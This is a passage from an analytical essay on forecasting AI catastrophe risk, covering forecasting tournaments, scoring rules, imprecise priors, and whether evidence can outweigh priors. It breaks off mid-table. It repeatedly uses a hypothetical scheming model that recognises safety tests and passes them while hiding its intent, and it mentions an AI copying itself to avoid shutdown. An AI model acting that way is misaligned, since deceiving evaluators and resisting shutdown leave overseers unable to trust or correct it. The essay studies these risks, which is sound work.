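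Ramsey and Savage interpreted these numbers as measures of how strongly a person believes something. A Popperian could accept this but say the numbers describe only a state of mind. But superforecasters have predicted elections and wars more accurately than other people, even though each of those events happens only once, so at least some credences about unique events carry information. And even if we can't say now what people will discover about controlling AI, as Popper's argument implies, we may still have reason to think one outcome more likely than another.

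Narayanan and Kapoor describe their objection as empirical, so better evidence could answer it, though they don't expect any soon. They don't rely on the Popperian view, and they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander's defence of probabilities for unique events.

### The tournament of 2022

Their main evidence about personal judgement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist. Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They made and discussed their forecasts in four stages, with incentives for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Because the organisers could not reward a correct prediction of extinction, on long-run questions they rewarded participants for predicting one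 another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

These were the estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The estimates of an AI expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differ by a factor of at least 100. The median odds are much closer, differing by a factor of about eight. Evidence eight times more likely in a world headed for extinction than in one that isn't would bring a typical superforecaster near the typical expert. The groups also disagreed about threats other than AI. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives their median probabilities of extinction from any cause by 2100 as 6% for the experts on all the threats, taken as one group, and 1% for the superforecasters.

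Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' explanations. Few contained a quantitative model of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. Participants mostly speculated, for example that an AI might persuade people to hand over critical systems, or might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

Few participants changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe this as puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when their mistakes would not be exposed for decades. In support, they report that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. However, the same pattern could arise if worried people sincerely believed that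 the danger was decades away.

A narrower range of estimates in later surveys wouldn't necessarily mean that forecasters had learned anything. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that under reciprocal scoring, participants can do well by staying close to the published medians from the first tournament.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about existential risk. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but consider these less persuasive and beyond the scope of their essay.

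### What the two sides disagreed about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two experts, and a concerned group of 11 experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

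The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio of the two groups' odds fell from about 330 to about 210. Many participants said they had changed their forecasts for reasons other than the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

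The groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The sceptics cared most about demonstrations of power-seeking and about lethal technologies, while the concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, so news that changed one group's views would often not affect the other's.

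Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. They disagreed about how long it would then take to far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were fairly similar when the bad outcomes included a large fall in population or well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics put the chance of such an outcome at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

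These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals. Each starting point is a reference class, and neither group could show the other that its own was right. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people choose a reference class by intuition.

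The disagreement doesn't seem to be mainly about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mostly over what would happen and what would cause it, and rarely over present facts. Evidence could in principle settle such differences, though some of it may arrive too late to be useful.

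### Forecasters and AI progress

Some of the tournament's short-run questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions and reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

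| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, an observer who had trusted both groups equally about AI progress should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But similar advances lie behind all four, so the true ratio is probably much closer to what each result gives alone, which is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Even the lower ratio weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's view that if we trust anyone's estimates, we should trust the superforecasters' more than the AI experts'. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

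The Forecasting Research Institute's later surveys show similar mistakes. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey about a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, and the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. The test's problems change over time, which limits the strength of this evidence. A reader also pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five.

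In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

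Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Forecasters who know they have repeatedly erred in one direction should correct for it now, since a Bayesian shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go.

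### Whether the skill carries over

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey that asked the panel whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

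Those numbers depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A government that saw only the two headline figures could easily think the panels disagreed far more than they did.

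Forecasters' accuracy on questions with known answers has not so far shown whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis of 38 such questions, the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The analysis could have missed a modest relationship, because it had so few questions and most were not about AI. Still, neither side can claim support from the better forecasters.

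Someone can underestimate AI progress without underestimating the danger. A sceptic who had expected slower progress should now expect powerful AI sooner. That alone would barely change their forecast of catastrophe by 2100 if they already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by then. It would matter more if having less time to prepare made a bad outcome more likely. Predicting test scores well is little evidence of skill at judging what goals an AI will have or how governments will respond to an accident.

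The same question applies to AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that nobody knows how quickly their accuracy falls on other kinds. The institute has begun publishing catastrophe forecasts from a group of language models. These forecasts are cheap to produce and frequent, but like the human ones, they have a track record only on more ordinary events.

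### Scoring rules and rare events

Even a long track record might not reveal who exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each forecast a separate set of events. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so for an event with a one-in-a-million chance, G's forecast is 10,000 times too high.

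Suppose we compare them with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, or with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. F does better only on events with a true probability *p* below G's minimum, *ε* = 0.01. Averaged over all events, F's expected advantage per forecast is

$$\text{log: }\int_0^{\varepsilon}\left[p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\right]dp\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}=0.000025$$

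$$\text{Brier: }\int_0^{\varepsilon}(\varepsilon-p)^2\,dp=\frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}\approx 0.0000003$$

Luck has a much larger effect. The score of a single forecast has a variance of about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores has a standard error of √(0.1/*N*). Reducing that to the size of F's advantage takes about 10⁸ forecasts for the logarithmic score and 10¹² for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor give the same figures for the number of forecasts we would need to be 95% sure that F outscored G, and they conclude that we can't detect this kind of overestimate from experience.

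That conclusion is too strong, because the numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 events would then be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would have a true probability below 1%, and a tester could ignore the rest by using only the events that F put below 1%. If G gave 1% to events that really had a one-in-a-million chance, 300 independent events would usually expose the mistake, since there would be only a 5% probability that none of them happened if each had a 1% chance.

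Testing forecasts of smaller probabilities takes more events. It would take about 30,000 events to distinguish a forecaster who says 1 in 10,000 from one who correctly says 1 in a million. Those events would also have to resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough for the result to be relevant, so the test requires the reference class that we lack.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0 gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so someone with a wide range of estimates has reason to report one near the top. But for a Bayesian, reporting a high estimate isn't necessarily a distortion. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should have a credence of about 0.5%, the average of the two.

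### Acting without a number

Others think governments should use forecasts more. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), which covers a panel discussion with Tetlock and Karger, presents probabilities as useful whenever people have to act under uncertainty. A common argument is that a government that refuses to name a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose a regulation would halve the risk of catastrophe, at a cost equal to 1% of what the catastrophe would destroy. On a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits, the regulation is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%, so a government that rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower.

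This works only if the government accepts those figures and decides by expected value. It might reject the regulation because it doubts that the risk would really halve, or because it uses a decision rule that doesn't need a single probability. Narayanan and Kapoor can also accept that every policy is a bet and still insist that the state explain its bet to the people it burdens.

They have a harder time avoiding implicit estimates in their own recommendations. They advise governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. That claim is a comparison of the risk with and without restrictions, so it needs a justification too, which they promised to give in a later essay. One reader objected that the risk could also turn out to be high, so governments should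 check whether their policies would help in that case as well. A policy that is harmless if the risk is negligible might do far too little if the risk is 20%.

They defend the difference in treatment by placing the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. This is reasonable if the alternative is to leave everyone alone. But a company that builds dangerous AI would impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, and those people could reasonably reject the belief that the risk is close to zero. Governments already require developers of new medicines and nuclear reactors to provide evidence of safety before they go ahead. We can't use the liberal principle to decide whether AI is more like a medicine or like ordinary software, and the answer depends partly on how dangerous AI is.

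A very low estimate is no better supported than a high one. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a P(doom) of 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic. Their threshold for optimism would therefore be about 0.015%, and no reference class supports an estimate that low either. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* suggests a more even-handed approach, in which policymakers separately assess the strength of the evidence that a risk will occur and of the evidence that it won't.

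Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that reference classes are a matter of degree, since even car insurers have no uniquely correct one. If so, the question is how much justification a given policy needs. They say explanation matters more when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly, so their argument is strongest against drastic measures such as halting AI development. It gives much less reason to reject a policy that imposes little burden, such as requiring companies to report serious accidents.

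Another reader of the essay objected that even a P(doom) everyone trusted would not be enough for a government to choose a policy, because it doesn't measure how much the policy would change the risk. For asteroids, we can estimate the risk if nobody does anything. AI has no such baseline, because people create the risk, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development. Two forecasters could both say 10% and give a government opposite advice about regulation, if one expects strict regulation and thinks it will prevent most disasters, while the other expects no regulation and thinks it would make no difference.

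## Using a set of priors instead of one

Someone who thinks the evidence about AI catastrophe is too weak to justify a single prior can still apply Bayes' rule to a range of priors. The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley all defended this approach. They held that a rational person shouldn't settle on one probability when the evidence doesn't justify it.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects using a set of priors but gives an example that shows its appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and a cleverer person with a faster computer would do no better with the same evidence. A range such as 10% to 80% seems more reasonable.

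Defenders of this view represent a state of belief with a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise, coherent credences. When evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, this turned priors on scheming from 1% to 50% into posteriors from 9% to 91%. Levi distinguished this state, in which a person has no exact credence, from that of a person who has one but can't identify it by introspection.

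### What a single number leaves out

Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. If we have watched a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses, our credence in heads on the next toss should be about 50%. Many Bayesians would also give 50% to heads on a coin they knew nothing about. The evidence is equally balanced in both cases, but there is much more of it for the first coin. With sets of probabilities, we can represent the first belief by 50% alone and the second by every value from 0 to 100%.

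The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that this difference can affect people's choices. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single prior can explain both preferences, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse. But someone who judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning would have both preferences, because that probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

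Defenders of precise credences reply that weight is reflected in how much new evidence changes a credence. By Laplace's rule, seeing one head raises the credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3 for the unknown coin but barely changes it for the well-tested coin. This accounts for the difference in weight but doesn't justify preferring to bet on the well-tested coin. Some critics think people in Ellsberg's experiment simply suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

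The width of a range is also a poor measure of how much evidence there is. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave us with a wide range even if each has told us a lot. Forecasters who still disagree about AI after months of argument may be like these witnesses.

Sets can also avoid the paradoxes of indifference. A uniform prior over the edge length of a cube is not uniform over its volume, but the set of all priors over edge length is equivalent to the set of all priors over volume. Sets are also useful when we don't understand how events are connected. If someone gives safety training and human oversight each a 60% probability of failing, and assumes the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 36%. Without that assumption, any probability from 20% to 60% is coherent.

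### A distribution over probabilities

A set of priors is different from a probability distribution over possible levels of risk. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, their credence in catastrophe is the mean, 25%, and they should bet accordingly. A set that contains 1% and 49% has no such mean, because the numbers in it have no weights.

The distribution can still matter if people can learn more before they act. Suppose one electrician's houses have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and all other houses have a 1% chance. A buyer who doesn't know who wired a house could use the average risk to price insurance for this year. But the buyer should also find out who did the wiring, because the best response differs greatly between a 50% risk and a 1% risk.

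A health economist applied this idea to AI in an entry for a prize competition in 2022. He surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's argument that took the invention of advanced AI for granted. To simulate one possible level of risk, he drew one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the answers. He repeated this 5,000 times. The headline figure depends heavily on how one averages:

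| Method | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Take the geometric mean of the odds for each question, then multiply the resulting probabilities | 18.7% |
| Take the ordinary mean for each question, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Simulate 5,000 levels of risk, then take the geometric mean of their odds | 1.6% |

A single low answer is enough to make a product low, even if the other answers are high. About half of the simulated risks were therefore below 3%, and the economist concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

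But 1.6% can't be the credence of someone who accepts the simulated distribution. About 7.6% of the simulated risks were above 35%, and those alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. The ordinary mean of the simulated risks is about 9.7%, which is the probability such a person should use for a bet. The economist replied that the distribution mattered more to his argument than any single figure.

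The simulation also mixes different people's answers. If Aida gives 10% at each of six steps and Bjorn gives 99%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Drawing each answer at random from either person gives an average of only 2.6%, because most draws combine Bjorn's high answers with some of Aida's low ones. The economist accepted that this was the best objection to his method, though he found only modest correlations between the answers in his survey.

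### Three decision rules

Without a single prior, we can't simply choose the option with the highest expected value. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several alternatives, including these three:

- Maximality rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every prior in the set.
- E-admissibility permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one prior in the set.
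- The worst-case rule, also known as Γ-maximin, selects the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest.

Consider a safety measure like the regulation discussed earlier, which is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is above 2%. It costs 1 unit and halves the risk *p* of losing 100 units, so the expected loss is 100*p* without it and 1 + 50*p* with it. A partial measure costs 0.6 units and reduces the risk by a quarter, for an expected loss of 0.6 + 75*p*. If our priors range from 0.1% to 30%, the rules give these verdicts:

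| Option | Expected loss at 0.1% | At 2% | At 30% | Maximality | E-admissibility | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 2 | 30 | Permitted | Permitted | Rejected |
| Partial measure | 0.675 | 2.1 | 23.1 | Permitted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Full measure | 1.05 | 2 | 16 | Permitted | Permitted | Selected |

The partial measure is never the best option. Doing nothing is better than the partial measure if the risk is below 2.4%, and the full measure is better than it if the risk is above 1.6%. E-admissibility therefore excludes the partial measure. Maximality permits it because neither alternative is better across the whole range. If the only options were the full measure and doing nothing, maximality and E-admissibility would always permit the same choices.

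The three rules disagree only when the range includes risks both above and below the 2% threshold. For a range of 3% to 30%, they all select the full measure, and for 0.1% to 1.5%, they all select doing nothing.

Maximality and E-admissibility give a government little guidance in the original case. Reducing the cost of the full measure from 1 unit to 0.9 lowers the threshold to 1.8%, but both rules still permit doing nothing. The government is therefore undecided rather than indifferent, since even a tiny discount would lead someone who valued the two options equally to choose the full measure.

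The worst-case rule does give an answer, but in this example the answer depends only on the top of the range. If the only alternative were to do nothing, the rule would favour the full measure at any cost below 15 units. At a cost of 14, the measure would cost more than its expected benefit under every prior below 28%, which is nearly the whole range.

Someone who spread their credence evenly over the range would have a mean risk estimate of about 15% and would buy the measure at its original price. Someone who spread it evenly over the logarithm of the risk would have a mean of about 5% and would also buy it. But the median of this second distribution is only 1.7%, so someone who mistakenly acted on the median would not buy the measure.

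### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no decision rule for ranges is satisfactory. He considers two bets on the same claim, which we can take to be that a certain model is scheming. Bet A loses $10 if the model is scheming and wins $15 if it isn't. Bet B wins $15 if the model is scheming and loses $10 if it isn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. A bookmaker offers Bet A and then immediately Bet B, and the bettor knows in advance that both are coming.

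Someone with a precise credence will always take at least one of the bets, since A is attractive below 60% and B is attractive above 40%. But maximality and E-admissibility both allow someone whose credences range from 10% to 80% to reject A and then reject B. The worst-case rule, applied to each bet separately, requires them to reject both, because A has an expected loss of $5 at 80% and B has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10%. By rejecting both, they give up a certain $5, the reverse of the sure loss in a Dutch book.

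One could avoid this by always betting as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. But Elga points out that if the evidence is too vague to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to justify paying exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100. One could also say that rejecting A obliges the bettor to accept B. Elga objects that a person who cares only about money faces the same choice about B whether or not they were offered A. Rejecting a bet also shouldn't change their credence in scheming.

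Levi accepted that a rational person may reject both bets and denied that they must use the same probability function for both choices. *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) goes further and argues that our intuitions about choices over time, taken as a whole, support imprecise credences.

A regulator can often avoid the problem by evaluating whole policies instead of one decision at a time. A bettor following the worst-case rule would accept the two bets as a package, since together they pay $5 under every prior. Governments, unlike Elga's bettor, also have reasons to stick to a plan, because companies and the public rely on it. Elga's argument is about perfectly rational agents, and it is a weaker objection to an institution using a range when it can't justify a single number.

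### When learning widens the range

Roger White, who also defended indifference, raised a different problem in 2010. In one version of his case, an auditor knows that a coin is fair and has credences from 10% to 80% that a model is scheming. A trustworthy colleague, who knows how the coin landed and whether the model is scheming, tells her that the coin landed heads if and only if the model is scheming. Bayes' rule then makes her credence in heads equal to her credence in scheming under every prior in her set, so her credence in heads goes from exactly 50% to a range of 10% to 80%.

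If the colleague had said that the coin landed heads if and only if the model was *not* scheming, the range would have been 20% to 90%. She knows beforehand that her credence in heads will become less precise whichever she hears. Philosophers call this dilation. The change from 1–50% to 9–91% after evidence of scheming isn't dilation, because equally strong evidence against scheming would have narrowed the range to about 0.1–9%.

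Dilation could also occur when people rely on an AI's testimony. Suppose an honest model always reports a coin toss correctly and a schemer always lies about it. If the model reports heads, the auditor's credence in heads will range from 20% to 90%, because she doesn't know how much to trust the model.

Dilation seems to make information harmful. Under the worst-case rule, a ticket that pays $100 if the coin lands heads is worth $50 to the auditor before her colleague speaks, and $10 or $20 afterwards, depending on what the colleague says. She might therefore pay her colleague not to speak.

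Defenders reply that the range for heads doesn't fully describe her beliefs. A committee member who thinks scheming unlikely now thinks heads unlikely, and one who thinks scheming likely now thinks heads likely. They have all learned how the coin relates to the model, but they still disagree about the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise warns that a range leaves out information in the full set. The reply makes dilation less puzzling as an account of belief, but it doesn't remove the worst-case rule's incentive to avoid information.

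### Choosing the set

A critic can also ask why the set should run from 0.1% to 30% rather than from 0.01% to 40%. If nothing justifies a single prior, it is hard to see what would justify two exact endpoints. Some defenders allow the boundaries to be vague, but someone must still decide roughly where they lie.

Including every coherent prior would avoid the need to choose among them, but the range of probabilities would then be too wide for evidence to narrow. If the set contains every probability of scheming strictly between 0 and 1, even evidence that is a thousand times more likely under scheming than otherwise leaves the range unchanged, because every posterior in that range follows from some prior in the set. People who want to learn from evidence must therefore use judgement to exclude some priors.

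A better reply is that the endpoints often don't need to be exact. Moving the top of the range from 30% to 40% doesn't change the result of any of the three rules for the safety measure at its original price. Under maximality and E-admissibility, the result depends on whether any reasonable prior lies below 2%. That is still a judgement, but people may find it easier to agree on than a single best estimate of the risk.

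The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield thinks that evidence always supports a precise credence, but that people with limited abilities needn't have one. On her view, someone who can't work out the right number could use a range as a practical tool.

### Testing how much the prior matters

Researchers who don't want their results to depend on one prior can repeat the calculation with several and report which conclusions change. This is called prior-sensitivity analysis. They can also work backwards from a decision. The safety measure is worth buying if the risk is above 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. If new evidence is ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't, the measure is worth buying for anyone whose prior odds were above 1 to 490, a probability of about 0.2%. People can then discuss whether a prior below 0.2% is reasonable, without agreeing on an exact one.

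Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, used sensitivity analysis on a question where the prior is at least as contentious, namely whether AI systems have subjective experience. Their model takes expert judgements about 206 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself differently from other things, and interprets them according to 13 perspectives on consciousness. They gave every system a prior of 1/6 and obtained these results with equal weight on each perspective, except that the likelihood ratios are for the aggregated evidence:

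| System | Median posterior | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | 28 |
| Chickens | 47% | 4.6 |
| Language models of 2024 | 8% | 0.43 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 0.6% | 0.05 |

Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that the language models had an 8% chance of being conscious. That figure depends on their prior of 1/6, which they chose partly because it made the differences between systems easy to see. With the same likelihood ratio of 0.43, a prior of 10% gives a posterior of about 5%, 50% gives 30%, and 90% gives 79%. People with different priors could therefore see the same evidence and disagree about whether the models were probably conscious.

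They found that the four systems kept the same ranking under every prior they tested, and that the overall evidence still counted against consciousness in language models. But each test gave all the systems the same prior, so if the likelihood ratios are fixed, the ranking could not have changed. Giving the systems different priors can change it. Someone who started at 50% for language models and 5% for chickens would end at about 30% and 19%, which puts language models above chickens instead of below them.

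Varying only the prior would not reveal problems with the likelihood ratios, which also depend on assumptions. When Shiller and colleagues used fewer categories for the strength of evidence, the evidence generally shifted the results in the same direction, but often by much less. Under one perspective, the posterior probability that humans were conscious fell from about 80% to 40%. Under another, the evidence raised or lowered the probability that language models were conscious depending on how firm the 50% prior was. Their model also treats many related indicators as independent, so it could count the same evidence more than once.

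### Conservative Bayesian inference

Safety engineers use a related method, conservative Bayesian inference, for software that must fail very rarely, such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. They state a few beliefs they can defend, consider every prior consistent with those beliefs, and report the most pessimistic result. This resembles the worst-case rule, but they use it to draw conclusions from test results rather than to choose an action.

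For example, suppose engineers are willing to say only that they have a credence of θ that a system never fails. They then run *n* tests that resemble its real use, and it passes them all. The worst prior puts the remaining credence on a single failure rate *x*, so the probability of failure on the next use is at most

$$\max_x\;\frac{(1-\theta)\,x(1-x)^n}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-x)^n}$$

After 100 passes, the worst case is a failure rate close to 1%. A much higher rate would almost certainly have caused a failure during testing, and a much lower one would rarely cause a failure at all. If the engineers began with 90% credence that the system never fails, the probability of failure on the next use is at most about 0.04%. If they began with 50%, it is at most about 0.28%. If they began with no credence that the system never fails, the method gives no useful limit, because some prior consistent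 with that starting point makes failure nearly certain despite the tests.

Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied the method to road tests of self-driving cars in 2019, and in 2020 they proposed using it in safety cases for systems that contain neural networks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

In a safety case about scheming, the assumption that tests resemble real use would be hard to defend. Engineers who are 90% confident that a model never fails might have to consider a prior that puts the other 10% on the model passing every test and then failing as soon as people rely on it. Under that prior, the probability of failure stays at 10% no matter how many tests the model passes.

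## Whether evidence can outweigh the prior

Subjective Bayesians can accept that priors are personal and still deny that this matters much, because people who share enough evidence usually end up with similar posteriors. Statisticians call this the washing out of priors. Savage and two colleagues wrote in 1963 that it was one reason people call empirical research objective. If priors washed out in this way for AI risk, the engineer with a 1% credence in scheming and the colleague with a 50% credence would only need to keep collecting data to reach similar credences.

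### What the convergence theorems require

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a well-known theorem about this in 1962. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, restate it using the largest disagreement between two people, *P* and *Q*, about any event *A*:

$$d(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

For the engineer and the colleague, this distance is at least 0.49. Suppose they see the same evidence, which eventually settles every question they have credences about, and the engineer gives probability 0 to every event to which the colleague does. The engineer must then assign probability 1 to the distance shrinking to zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that if the colleague also gives probability 0 to every event to which the engineer does, the colleague must assign probability 1 to this as well.

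Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved a similar result for hypotheses stated in a formal language, with evidence that consists of answers to a series of yes-or-no tests. They showed that each person's credence in every true hypothesis will tend to 1, and that the largest difference between the two people will tend to 0, if two conditions hold:

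- Neither person rules out anything that the other considers possible.
- For any two possible worlds, at least one of the tests would give different results.

The result still holds if the testers choose each test based on the outcomes of earlier ones. "Will" here means "with probability 1" according to the people's own priors. Nielsen and Stewart quote the philosopher Clark Glymour's complaint that such a theorem shows only that rational Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, not that they will find it.

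The condition about ruling things out can fail even when two people's credences are close. Credences of 1% and 99% in scheming satisfy it, but credences of zero and one in a million don't, because no evidence can raise a credence of zero. Few people claim that scheming is impossible, but anyone may overlook a hypothesis and so give it no weight. Gaifman and Snir also found that priors which rule out less have to be more complex. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require people to meet the condition. They prove that a weaker condition guarantees only that a person will be certain the two will either reach agreement or polarise.

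In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) considers two forecasters who repeatedly issue probabilities for the whole future. Either their forecasts converge or at least one forecaster is discredited, which roughly means that someone could make unlimited money by betting against that forecaster. This suits forecasts of AI progress, where results arrive every few months. But a bet on human extinction would never pay out, so it can't discredit a forecaster in time.

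### Why there is no deadline

These theorems describe what happens in the limit of endless evidence. Gaifman and Snir say that, without further assumptions, nobody can estimate how long convergence will take. For example, the hypotheses "this model will never turn on its developers" and "this model will turn on them once it can win" may imply the same behavior every day until the model can win. The evidence in the theorems eventually settles every question, including whether there is a catastrophe. Two forecasters who disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 should therefore agree in 2101, but governments need an answer much sooner.

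Scheming also makes the condition about tests hard to meet. An aligned model and a schemer that recognises a safety test will both behave well in it. If the schemer recognises every test developers have, no amount of testing will distinguish the two.

In the earlier invented example, an honest model passed a test 99% of the time and a schemer passed 95% of the time. If the results were independent, 112 passes in a row would bring the engineer's and the colleague's estimates within one percentage point of each other, and both would think scheming unlikely. But a schemer that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones. Suppose 95% of schemers would recognise the whole series and pass every test, while honest models still fail each test 1% of the time by accident. An honest model would then pass all 112 tests only 32% of the time, so a perfect record would be about three times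 as likely from a schemer as from an honest model.

A schemer's weights must differ from those of a model that would never betray its developers. The ideal reasoner in Gaifman and Snir's theorem knows every truth of arithmetic, and running a neural network is arithmetic, so it could work out from the weights what the model would do in any situation. Developers have the weights too, but they can't yet interpret them well enough to do this. The obstacle is therefore partly a lack of evidence and partly developers' inability to use the evidence they have.

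### Two observers

If the engineer and the colleague agree on the likelihood ratio, Bayes' rule gives these credences in scheming:

| Likelihood ratio | Engineer | Colleague | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 1% | 50% | 49 |
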